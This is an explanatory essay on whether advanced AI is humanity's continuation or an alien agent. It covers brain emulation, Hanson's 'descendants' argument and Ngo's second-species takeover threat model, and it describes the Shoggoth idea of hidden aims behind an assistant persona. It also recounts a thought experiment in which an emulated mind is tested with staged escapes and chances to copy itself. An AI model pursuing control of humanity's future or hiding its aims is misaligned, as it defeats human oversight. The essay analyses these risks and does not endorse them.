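# Is advanced AI a continuation of humanity or an alien kind of agent, and what does the answer change about risk?

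## What does it mean to call an AI a continuation of humanity, or alien?

Some writers see advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a continuation of humanity, usually because it inherits human culture, thought or values. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, called future AIs "literally our descendants" in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). Others hold the alien-agent view, that advanced AI is a new kind of agent whose thinking and aims need not resemble ours. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, warns in *An Alien Mind* (2026) of an intellect that comes from a fundamentally different process than the one that produced ours.

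The dispute covers two kinds of machine. Engineers program or train de novo AI without copying any particular brain, and every AI system now in use is of this kind. An emulation (also "upload" or "em") would be a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built an emulation of a human being, but the idea is useful for testing what people mean when they call a machine human.

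Most current AI assistants and agents are built on a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in a vast body of mostly human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve later predictions. Post-training is further training towards behaviour the developers want, such as polite and honest answers, or towards solving tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Developers turn a model into an agent by letting it use tools and work through many steps towards a goal. Human text enters mostly during pretraining, whereas post-training on tasks rewards whatever works, whether or not a person would have done it that way. Much of the later argument therefore depends on how much each stage contributes to the finished system.

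Value alignment is the degree to which an AI holds and acts on values that people would endorse, including in unfamiliar situations. Pachocki distinguishes it from goal alignment, which is roughly whether the AI tries to do what someone asked. If a company tells an agent to reduce the number of customer complaints, a goal-aligned agent tries to lower that number, while a value-aligned agent also keeps the complaints form running, even if nobody told it to. Pachocki acknowledges that the distinction is blurry, because anyone who cares about a goal has to guess the intent behind it. Alignment failures matter most when they pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. This includes futures where people survive but never regain control of their affairs.

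### Five claims in one word

Calling an AI a "continuation" of humanity or "alien" makes at least five claims at once, about where it came from, how it thinks, what it can do, what it values, and whether it belongs to "us". An AI can be human in one of these respects and alien in another, so the two words are not ends of a single scale. Different evidence bears on each claim.

Causal origin is the easiest to check. An AI continues humanity in this sense if people, or things people made, caused it to have its features. Developers' records of the training data and method are evidence of this, and an experiment could add more by training the same network on different text to see what changes. Hardly anyone denies that today's AI comes from humans in this sense, so the claim settles less than it seems to. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson counts as a descendant any later thing that an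 earlier thing causes and that shares its tendency to cause more of the same. He accepts that this makes a novel a descendant of its author and, technically, makes pebbles descendants of the kicked pebble that knocks them along. He asks more of a descendant worth favouring, above all many inherited features and good prospects of spreading.

Origin also has two parts that are easy to confuse, the material and the process. A language model's material is mostly human writing. The process repeats a simple numerical adjustment on an enormous scale and has little in common with growing up. Hanson emphasizes the material and Pachocki emphasizes the process, but they could agree on the facts about both.

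A shared origin does not guarantee a shared way of thinking, meaning the concepts a system uses and the steps by which it gets from a question to an answer. Hanson expects our AI descendants to come to think differently from us. In the Quillette essay, he describes them spreading out through the space of possible minds and creating more spectacular kinds there. A reader objected, beneath Hanson's post on descendants, that AIs do not think as we do and might as well be alien invaders. They could both be right, since Hanson's claim was about lineage and the reader's was about cognition. Behaviour alone is weak evidence of how a system thinks, since two pupils can give the same answer to a sum when one remembers it and the other counts on her fingers. A system's mistakes are better evidence, and so is interpretability research, in which researchers look inside a network for the structures that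 produce its behaviour.

A profile of abilities is the pattern of what a system does well and badly. Testing an AI against people on many kinds of task would show whether its strengths cluster as human strengths do. An uneven profile makes an AI hard to measure, but not necessarily less important. Pachocki points out that a system can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, so long as it surpasses enough of them. A profile unlike a human's is also poor evidence of an alien mind, since even a chess program has one, and people don't take that as a sign that it has an alien outlook.

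A system's values are what it aims at and what it would refuse to give up. Whether an AI's values resemble those people actually have is a separate question from whether people would endorse them, since a tyrant's values are human too. Value alignment concerns endorsement. The evidence for it has to come from behavior, because a model trained on a great deal of writing about honesty can discuss it well without being honest. Behavior is the strongest evidence in situations unlike those in training and when the AI believes nobody is watching.

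Unlike origin or thinking, membership of "us" can't be established by measurement. To call an AI one of us is to hold that a future it controlled would still be our future. Findings about its origin or thinking can support that view, but only if we also assume that origin or thinking is what matters. A second reader of Hanson's post challenged that assumption for origin, arguing that people seldom give moral weight to descendants merely because they are descendants, and care instead about particular human beings and about traits that humans share.

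Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, these people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone, or to want things that would leave the future worthless. According to the charge, both beliefs are false, so the extra fear is only partiality towards one's own group. Carlsmith replies that the argument depends entirely on the claim that the beliefs are false. He is right, and his reply moves the dispute from whether AIs belong to our group back to what they value, where evidence can bear on it.

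### What "alien" can mean

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who study the inside of language models, distinguish four things that "alien" can refer to: capability, goals, ideas that humans were unlikely to reach, and concepts that humans cannot form.

A system has alien capabilities if it exceeds people in some respects and differs from them in others. To describe alien goals, Pierucci and colleagues use the "Shoggoth" hypothesis, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. It holds that the underlying network is itself an agent, perhaps with inscrutable aims, and that the friendly assistant is a role it plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed a less unsettling account, the persona selection model. On this account, pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. People can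 analyse that character's beliefs and goals in roughly ordinary psychological terms. Training could still give the character bad traits, but they would be recognisable.

An alien idea might be a line of research that makes scientific sense but that no existing community of scientists would be likely to propose. People could still understand and test it once someone wrote it down, just as they can describe a goal they find repugnant. Part of an AI would be beyond human description only if it used concepts that humans cannot form. People can form concepts they have no word for. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue where English has one, yet an English speaker can quickly learn the distinction. Pierucci and colleagues have in mind an internal structure that researchers can locate, manipulate and connect to behaviour, although nobody can say what it represents.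 They say it is an open empirical question whether trained models contain any such structure. Evidence for one would be hard to interpret, because researchers might fail to describe something only because they had poor tools or too little time.

Of the five claims, alien capability falls under the one about the profile of abilities, and alien goals fall under the one about values. Alien ideas and alien concepts both fall under the one about the way of thinking, though an alien idea is a much weaker sign of a foreign mind than an alien concept. None of these four terms concerns who counts as "us".

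Clearer definitions would probably not end the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises, and compared optimists with pessimists. Of 1,943 conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk. On that topic, the two groups disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. Definitions played a distinctively larger role in the debate about AI and human relationships. But speakers left about 40 percent of their definitional premises unstated, compared with 5 percent of their forecasts. These figures are rough, because the sample is one podcast's guest list and the models had to infer the unstated premises. They suggest that clarifying the word "alien" would remove some confusion but would not resolve the disagreements over hard predictions.

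### Four cases

Four beings show how some of the claims can be true while others are false. One is a girl adopted as a baby by a family in another country. She grows up with a language and customs her birth parents do not know. The others are an emulation, a current language-model agent, and a visitor from another planet.

| Claim | Child raised abroad | Emulation | Language-model agent | Visitor from another planet |
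|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal origin | Human parents; a culture that is human but not theirs | A copy of one person's brain | Mostly human text, through a process unlike growing up | Separate evolution, with no human part in it |
| Way of thinking | Human | The copied person's, if the copy is accurate | Overlaps with human concepts; how far is an open question | Unknown |
| Profile of abilities | Human | Human at first, though perhaps faster and easy to duplicate | Above people on some tasks, below them on others | Unknown, apart from space travel |
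| Values | Human, and possibly at odds with her birth parents' | The copied person's, at the moment of copying | Developers train towards chosen principles; conduct in new situations is uncertain | Unknown; could be kind or hostile |
| One of "us"? | Yes | In dispute | In dispute | Not by descent |

Belonging to humanity doesn't depend on shared values. The child's birth parents might dislike everything she believes, but no one would call her an alien. The emulation matches a human being more closely than any other machine in the table, yet people still argue over whether it would belong. The visitor has no tie to humanity, but it might keep its promises and leave people in peace, and so treat them better than some humans have.

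Every row in the language-model agent's column is mixed or unsettled, so each camp can find support there. The column also describes only one way of building AI. The definition of de novo AI allows for a system that learned mainly by trial and error, with little human text, and such a system would be more like the visitor.

### The second-species argument

The alien comparison enters the assessment of risk chiefly through an analogy with animals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave it the label "second species" argument (Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*; AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). Intelligence let humans build complex societies and advanced technology, and so gave them more control over the world than any other species has. If AIs become better than people at the tasks by which people keep that control, and do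 not want to obey, humanity could drop to second place. Ngo divides the argument into four premises:

- People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will conflict with what people want.
- Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo argues that there is a significant chance of this outcome unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. In his conclusion, he reasons that many training environments reinforce the pursuit of goals, and that those goals will sometimes widen in scope. He adds that human desires are complex, and that the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals can't adequately capture them.

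Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart collect other versions in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, including Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy alongside much more intelligent machines. They also list objections. One is that intelligence does not seem to bring dominance among animals in general, since elephants are far cleverer than moths and have not subdued them. A later objection, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that powerful countries often control weaker ones without wiping them out. The objection most relevant to continuation is that humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, the knowledge they pass on through speech and artifacts. This weakens the case that a single AI would dominate through superior intelligence alone. It is less reassuring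 about language models, which start out with much of that knowledge already absorbed, and Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among many AIs to matter as AI moves beyond human level.

The argument rests on two of the five claims, those about abilities and values. None of Ngo's four premises requires a foreign origin or inhuman concepts, and an AI that had learned everything from human books could satisfy them all. The word "species" suggests the other three claims too, but there the analogy is loose. People choose what an AI learns from and can test it before they release it, whereas gorillas played no part in raising humans. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, drew a different lesson from the comparison. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he expects conflict between two species that both want to be dominant, and calls a merger of humans and machines probably the best case.

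A third group of writers thinks both camps are wrong about what kind of thing AI is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), regard it as a "normal" technology like electricity, and object that utopians and doomsayers both treat it as something like a separate species. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a large model as a way for people to use what other people have learned. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, repeat the claim that it is a category error to see such models as self-motivated agents in the making. If this group is right, AI is neither a continuation of humanity nor an alien agent. It could still carry human culture, as a printed book does, but it would have no aims of its own to compare with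 ours, and the danger would come from what people and institutions do with it.

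## Do mind uploads and AI built from scratch differ in kind?

An emulation would start as a copy of a particular person. Its memories and values would come from the scanned brain, so its makers would not have to choose them. AI built from scratch starts as a network filled with random numbers and ends up with whatever knowledge and aims its training produces. This gives emulations a much stronger claim to continue humanity than any current AI has. It is less clear how much of that claim would survive once people began to copy and edit emulations, or whether a machine that has only learned from human writing can have some of the same claim.

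### How to make an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain, mapping it and running a model of it. Researchers would record the living brain to learn which neurons fire, when, and in response to what. After the subject's death, they would preserve the brain chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope would photograph each slice, and software would trace every neuron from one slice to the next, with people correcting its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, the junctions between neurons.

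To turn the map into a running model, researchers need equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how synapses strengthen or weaken with use. They adjust the unknown numbers in these equations until the model reproduces the earlier recordings. Then they connect the model to a robot or a simulated body, which supplies sights and sounds and carries out the model's movements.

Neuroscientists think that memories and habits exist as physical differences in the brain, largely in which neurons connect and how strongly. An upload that reproduced those differences accurately enough would remember the same childhood as the original person and worry about the same relatives. Nobody would have to define kindness or list the person's values. Training an AI from scratch doesn't copy a brain in this way, so the AI may or may not care about what its developers care about.

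Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it merely gives the same outputs as the brain, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A convincing imitation of a person is therefore not enough to count as an emulation. A simulation and an emulation could behave identically in familiar situations but differently in new ones, where value alignment matters most.

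### How far the work has come

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten for a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and several for the fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain present a map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system (*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, 2026). It contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, 2026). The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. A human sample of about the same size, roughly a millionth of the brain, contains some 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked 104 of them.

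In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, cleaning its head with its forelegs, turning towards a smell and eating. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian article on whether a map of connections is enough to run a brain, distinguishes what researchers had measured from what they had assumed. The map supplied the wiring of 139,255 neurons and the number of synapses between them. Researchers had used machine learning to predict from images which chemical each synapse uses. In the brain model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, a neuron builds up charge from incoming current, gradually leaks it, and fires and resets when it reaches a threshold. The model gives every neuron the same threshold because nobody can measure each neuron's own.

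Even this crude model had some success. When Shiu's team switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The team then tested the model's predictions by using light to activate the corresponding neurons in living flies. Some predictions held and others failed.

The link between brain and body was weaker. In *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Eon's Andregg told Mindplex that the team could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. The team instead took signals that the brain is known to send for certain movements and connected them to an existing model of a fly's body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the result a work in progress. Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome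 could also steer a digital fly, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's wiring can make a digital fly walk, lifelike walking is poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposes a better test, which is to look inside the model for known signs of working memory, such as the activity that tracks which way a fly's head is pointing.

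Most such models also cannot learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 assessment, calls the worm model BAAIWorm the most advanced simulation of a whole organism, and its synapses stay fixed. A human emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but would form no new memories. Drugs and lack of sleep change how people learn and feel by acting on the molecules involved, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might drift into being a recognisable but changed person, like someone after years of medication. A copy could therefore have the right values at first and gradually lose them without anyone editing it.

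Money is another obstacle. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and that human checking would add $7 to $21 billion (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*). The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030. Even at that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $86 billion.

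The 2026 assessment concludes that human emulation is unlikely to arrive before AGI. Its author expects the work to take about a year or more even with a superintelligent AI's help, because tissue takes weeks to prepare and researchers would want to test the method on mice before destroying a human brain. The author made many of the estimates with an AI model's help and calls them rough. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) also describes progress towards detailed human emulation as modest, and says emulation may take decades if it happens at all.

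### A mind we know how to judge

The case for a difference in kind is that people would already know a lot about an emulation when it first ran. They could choose whom to scan based on decades of conduct, and ask that person's friends and employers how she behaved under pressure and whether she kept her word. They would also have some idea of what might go wrong, since doctors and courts have long experience with grief, greed and exhaustion. AI built from scratch has no life before its training to examine, and its politeness may have causes unlike those behind any person's politeness.

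In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon calls emulations a relatively known quantity for this reason. People could therefore design safeguards before the technology arrived. She also points out that emulations might run much faster than brains. If a project four years ahead of its rivals ran its emulations at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety. This would require plenty of spare hardware. The 2026 assessment estimates that a single emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips, so the first emulations would probably not offer this advantage.

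Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulated workers, thinks uploads and AI built from scratch would affect biological humans in much the same way. Either way, humans would have to retire, because machines would run a world too fast and complicated for them. The economy could grow enormously, and whether a particular person starved would depend mostly on how well people had insured themselves and shared. Neither scenario offers much assurance of stability in the long run.

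Yet most people who compared the two after Hanson's talks on the book seemed to prefer AI built from scratch. Some worried that emulations would have miserable lives. Hanson replies that we should count those lives as worth living unless they were much worse than the typical human life in history. He suspects that the main objection is loss of status. People can easily imagine an emulation beating them at everything they compete over and then laughing at them, but they are much less likely to compare themselves with a very alien machine. This is only his impression from about sixty talks, but it suggests that resembling humans can make a successor less welcome.

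The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that emulations would be so human. Writing for Econlib in 2016, he objected that Hanson tacitly assumes throughout his analysis that "ems are just as human as you or me". Caplan argued that if Hanson were undecided about this, half of the book would have been about biological humans, and he put the actual share at about 2 percent. He expects employers to copy robot-like people, so that in practice emulations would differ only modestly from other general AI.

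Caplan also thinks that human-like emulations would be more dangerous than robot-like ones, which would leave biological humans in charge. Human-like emulations would develop their own identity and loyalties, and a conflict with biological humans could end in genocide. The speed at which emulations live would increase this danger. If they lived a thousand subjective years in each calendar year, they would go through forty generations of twenty-five years. If each generation had a 1 percent chance of going to war with biological humans, the chance of war within one calendar year would be about a third.

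His point about selection is persuasive, but it weakens the case for a difference in kind less than he supposes. An unusually docile and hard-working person is still a person, with a childhood and a record that others can examine. Emulating only such people would make the population of emulations unrepresentative of humanity, but we would still know what each one was like at the start. His remarks on conflict concern a later period, after emulations have lived apart from their originals for many generations.

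### What copying and editing would do

*3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, uses the example of Stalin to show that an upload's values can be human and still be a tyrant's. Wanting what is good for someone else for that person's own sake is unusual enough that we have a special word for it, love. Societies cope with ordinary selfishness through laws and locks, which work because no individual is vastly more capable than everyone else.

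Uploads could escape that limit. They could run faster than people, make backups and copies of themselves, and perhaps improve their own minds. They would not be aligned with one another either, so each would have reason to fear that a less scrupulous upload would improve itself faster. The essay's author concludes that people need aligned AI to enforce the law among minds of very unequal ability before they can safely have uploads. The author also proposes that a person and all their copies share a single vote, because otherwise anyone with enough hardware could create a majority.

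Even so, uploads would be less risky than the worst AI built from scratch. According to the essay, most people have a conscience and some sense of fairness, and they are less misaligned than a machine that cares only about making paperclips. A selfish upload would probably want to live in a world with other people.

Salamon thinks a world of emulations would change over time. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can do it faster, so emulation would lead either to AGI or to some lasting halt in research. She compares the brain to badly organised computer code, which is hard to improve on purpose, but anyone with a digital brain could try out variations and copy whichever worked best. Employers could save a copy of a worker at peak productivity and restart from it whenever the worker tired. A government could use the same method to keep its citizens loyal. A clan of copies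 of one person might take over by hacking or by outcompeting everyone else. Competition could also remove parts of human nature that do not help people do their jobs. Even so, Salamon tentatively concludes that emulation would improve humanity's chances.

Breeding smarter uploads would be an especially risky form of editing. Developers could make random changes to an emulated brain, keep the versions that scored best on intelligence tests, and repeat the process. They would not need to understand the brain, so they could not tell what else they were changing. Selecting for intelligence does nothing to preserve kindness, so values could drift. Most random changes would do harm, leaving many psychologically broken copies, and only people who could tolerate that would volunteer. The first uploads might already be risk-takers, since early scanning would probably destroy the brain.

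Long pauses between rounds would help, because they would give the improved minds time to work out how to protect their values. But everyone able to run the process would have to agree to wait. An upload whose values were only partly corrupted could also create a world much worse than people hoped for but still better than extinction, and human malice leaves some chance of a world worse than extinction.

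Bradley and Saad describe an extreme case of editing in a thought experiment about an emulation called Emma. A company builds her from scans of thousands of volunteers, setting many of her parameters to averages across their brains. At first she is too incoherent to have beliefs. After trial and error equivalent to millions of years of brain activity, she begins to think clearly, and the company starts to test her values. It tricks her into believing she has escaped, and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. It also regularly resets her to states in which she works well, such as believing she has just had a nap and a pleasant holiday.

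Bradley and Saad use the story to argue that aligning a conscious being could involve wronging it terribly. The story also shows that a model of a human brain need not inherit anyone's values. Emma wasn't copied from a specific person whose character anyone could investigate, and by the time she goes on sale, her values are the ones that survived the company's tests. Her makers have done to a simulated brain roughly what developers do to a language model in post-training. The reassuring features of an emulation come from copying one person accurately and then leaving the copy alone. A company that wanted a productive worker would have reasons to choose a different starting point and to alter the result.

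### Partial emulations and the order of arrival

The dangers also depend on what researchers develop first. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that emulation looks safer if it comes sooner, because processors would be slower and its effects more gradual. They are less confident that it would help to scan brains before scientists fully understand them, but think it would, since society would then start out with more emulations. In their scenarios, the risk depends heavily on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processors, and open research makes it safer. But if processing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise world politics, and openness could add to the danger.

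Recent hardware estimates are somewhat reassuring about how quickly emulations could multiply. The 2026 assessment estimates that the world's stock of AI chips will reach the equivalent of 40 million by the end of that year. Together they could run about 2,000 emulations, so an early population would be small unless the method became much more efficient.

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), considered whether people should want emulation before AI. Hanson quotes his view that this order would probably reduce the risk of the transition to AI, and fairly adds that Bostrom found it very unclear which path was safer overall. Bostrom reasoned that getting emulations first would mean going through two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to AI. Emulations might help the second go better, but the first carries its own risks.

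People who set out to build brain emulations might produce brain-like AI instead. Salamon notes that faster computers, better brain imaging and better models of neurons would speed up both. Critics have recently used this to argue that emulation research does more harm than good. Some components of the brain are much harder to copy than others, so researchers would learn to reproduce parts of it long before they could reproduce a person. A partial emulation need not talk or resemble a mind at all. It might be an accurate model of how a neuron changes over several days. If it captured something that makes human brains powerful, AI developers could use it, and they have more money and experience for doing so than neuroscientists.

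The critics add that a system could be very capable with only some parts of the brain copied correctly, while a copied mind might need nearly all of them to be a decent person. Researchers who did not know how a component worked would also be tempted to train a substitute that did the same job. The more substitutes they used, the less reason there would be to expect the result to have human values. It might behave like the original for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge, because the substitutes would learn from experience differently from a brain.

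The 2026 assessment estimates that investing $100 million in emulation research would bring AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI. The critics can accept that estimate. They attribute the small contribution to neuroscience's limited progress so far, and they are warning about a programme that comes close to success. They also concede that mapping the brain's connections may be harmless or even useful if researchers do not work out its learning rules along the way. But an emulation that could not learn would have little value, so an ambitious programme would eventually have to work out those rules.

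### Is a language model a partial upload?

Some people think current AI already blurs the line between uploads and AI built from scratch. Language models learn from the products of human thought, so on this view they are closer to uploads than to aliens. The argument is that a learning system can recover hidden causes from their effects. A network trained on flat photographs can infer the three-dimensional shape of a room. Similarly, a network that predicts what people write may have to model what they were thinking. To continue a detective story well, for example, it helps to track what the detective knows and what the murderer is hiding.

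Text records a great deal about minds, including the concepts people use, the reasons they give and the stories they tell about their motives. Arguments and apologies show what people expect of one another. But writers leave out most of what passes through their heads, including much that they never put into words, even privately. A recipe doesn't record how the dough felt in the cook's hands, or the memory of her mother that made her choose it. Published text often omits the failed drafts, and people who write little barely appear in it. The motives people write down may also be excuses. A reader with a human body and upbringing can fill many of these gaps from experience, whereas a network has to fill them with whatever improves its predictions.

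Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could learn her style and opinions well enough to convince a reader. If asked about a childhood event she never wrote down, it would probably invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of her brain, so many different mechanisms could write the same pages.

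A person who wrote a thousand words in a diary every day for sixty years would leave about 22 million words, or about 130 megabytes of text. The 2026 assessment puts the wiring information in a human brain at a few petabytes, more than ten million times as much. Much of that wiring may have no bearing on who the person is, so the ratio may overstate what the diary leaves out, though nobody knows by how much.

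A language model learns from far more text than one diary, but the extra text comes from other people. That text helps the model learn how people in general think and write, but it doesn't restore any one writer's unwritten memories. In this respect the model resembles Emma at the start, a mixture of many people with no particular original. The model is even further from its sources than Emma is from hers, because her makers averaged measurements of brains, while the model learns only from writing.

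People who disagree about whether language models are partial uploads may be using different definitions. The essay on uploading counts a system as an upload if it reproduces an individual's behaviour accurately enough, even if it is an ordinary language model trained on people in general and then on that individual. By the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, the same system would be a simulation unless it also produced that behaviour for the same internal reasons as the individual. Whether a language model resembles a brain internally is an empirical question.

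The comparison with an alien is also a weak test, because almost any language model is closer to an upload than an alien would be, at least in where its knowledge comes from. The model could still be very different from both. An upload is reassuring because it has one person's memories and character. A model does not acquire these by reading what millions of people wrote, though it does acquire a wide knowledge of human values, including the values of people it would be terrible to copy.

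### Uploading with more steps

If copying a person is the surest way to get a powerful machine with that person's values, developers might try to work toward a copy gradually. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* begins by observing that a fast emulation of a person would probably still care about the original, which would make it an example of a more capable agent aligned with a less capable one. The author suspects that this may be essentially the only example, and that any AI truly aligned with a person would have to contain something close to an emulation of that person.

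Without a brain scanner, the program would have to learn about its owner gradually, from her behaviour and from the science of minds and brains. It would act on its best current guess about her interests while continuing to improve that guess. It would also have to accept correction, treating itself as an unfinished copy of her. If all went well, it would eventually know her so thoroughly that it worked like an emulation of her.

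Learning to predict someone may not produce a copy of her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, compares a system trained on prediction to an alien actress who must work out what a human will do next. Predicting a friend's next remark is much harder than producing one plausible remark in her voice, because it requires judging how likely each of her possible remarks is. A system that does this well might have to be cleverer than the friend, and could have thoughts and perhaps aims that she lacks. Language models learn by prediction, so the same worry applies to the claim that they are partial uploads.

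The proposal would make prediction easier by giving the learner data from the person's brain and body as well as a record of her actions. At first the data would be recent enough to nearly reveal her next choice. Trainers would then supply older and older data, so that the learner had to reproduce more of her decision-making process. They would start with an untrained network, because a large existing model might already be much more capable than the person it was meant to copy.

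Nobody has shown that this would work. The author thinks the hardest part is arranging the training so that the system has to predict only the person, and not the world around her. If she glances up because a door slams, modeling doors as well as people would help the system predict the glance, so training could still produce a general-purpose predictor. The author also expects the method to be much less efficient than ordinary AI development, and expects a finished copy to drift from its original unless it keeps studying her.

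The proposal is meant to align one machine with one person. Its author does not believe in "human values" shared by everyone, and would prefer a world of competing emulations to a single benevolent machine. Even if the proposal worked perfectly, it would not solve the Stalin problem, because a faithful copy of a cruel person would be aligned with that person and dangerous to everyone else.

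## Are AIs descendants of human culture?

Language models learn from what millions of people wrote, and some writers think that is enough to make AIs humanity's offspring. The idea is older than language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would one day carry on human culture without human help, and suggested that people think of those machines as their children.

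### Mind children

In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) describes the history of life as a series of ever faster ways to accumulate useful information. DNA accumulates it slowly because each evolutionary experiment requires a new body. An animal that learns can change its habits many times in one life. Once animals could teach one another, first by example and later through language, a discovery could outlive its discoverer. Moravec thought modern technical society was rediscovering in years what biological evolution had taken millions of years to find.

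In passages from *Mind Children* collected by organism.earth, Moravec granted that culture still depended entirely on human beings. He expected this to end when machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves. Culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He denied that this would be oblivion, which makes him an early successionist, someone who thinks it acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. In a 1995 Wired interview quoted by Elon University, he argued that people have Stone Age brains, ill suited to cities of millions, and could build "robot children" to fit the new conditions.

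Moravec expected these children to resemble us in some ways and to be like nothing the world had seen in others. In the plan he described in *After Life*, robots would get many of their habits from experience. A program would make the robot repeat whatever usually came before a success, such as a full battery, and avoid whatever usually came before trouble, such as a near collision. An owner could train it further by saying "good" or "bad". A robot might even learn kindness, but that would depend on whether its designers made it register trouble whenever its model of another mind showed distress.

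Descent alone did not satisfy Moravec, either. He found it disappointing to think of people listening while their artificial progeny explained great discoveries in baby talk. He proposed a form of uploading in which a robot surgeon replaces the brain with a running simulation, layer by layer, while the patient stays awake. But he also thought minds in machines would trade memories so freely that each would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences. By then an upload would also be largely a product of shared culture, and it would matter less whose brain it had started from.

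In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) answered yes, "but they will be our children", and he took up the phrase "mind-children" for them. He saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them", partly because he expected people to replace their own brains piece by piece and become machines themselves. Much of what a human baby will be like depends on chance, he noted, but somebody has to choose what mind-children know and how many of them to make. Minsky asked who should decide, and he thought no popular ethical system was ready for such questions.

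### Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson turned this family metaphor into a claim about evolution. He sets it out in his 2023 Quillette essay and in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Selection acts on anything that tends to cause more things like itself, with or without DNA.
2. In humans, cultural evolution (change in ideas and habits through copying, variation and selection) now outweighs the evolution of DNA.
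3. AIs inherit human culture, and will pass it on when they help to build later AIs.
4. AIs are therefore our descendants, literally.
5. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even strange ones, and to be wary of rivals living alongside them, even similar ones.
6. Human-level AIs do not exist yet, so they are future descendants and not coexisting rivals. Anyone whose instincts say to fight them is making an evolutionary mistake.

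Hanson knows that his definition of "descendant" includes some odd cases. He ranks them by how much they inherit and how long their line is likely to last.

| Case | What it inherits | Prospects of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Kicked pebbles that knock others along | A direction of movement | Friction soon ends it |
| An avalanche | Movement, again | Longer, but still soon over |
| A computer virus | Its program | Probably short, though better if the copies can change |
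| A novel | Some similarity to its author | May inspire similar novels, but depends on people to do so |
| Advanced AI | Nearly all the culture it is able to absorb | Likely to reproduce and spread widely |

He thinks a descendant worth indulging should inherit many of our features, have good prospects of spreading, need our support, and do little harm to our other descendants. He expects that advanced AIs will probably do well by these standards. AIs already absorb most of the culture they can, and their capacity to absorb it is growing. Many may have bodies like ours. They will lack our DNA, but he regards DNA as a temporary way of encoding behaviour.

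Hanson passes quickly over whether AIs would harm our other descendants, which is the point he and his opponents disagree about. An AI that killed people's children would fail this test even if it had learned from a great many human books. AIs' need for support also changes with time. Today's systems need people to build their chips and keep the power on, but an AI able to run the world would no longer need anyone's support. His criteria therefore support looking after weak, harmless AIs, but give much less reason to hand power to strong ones.

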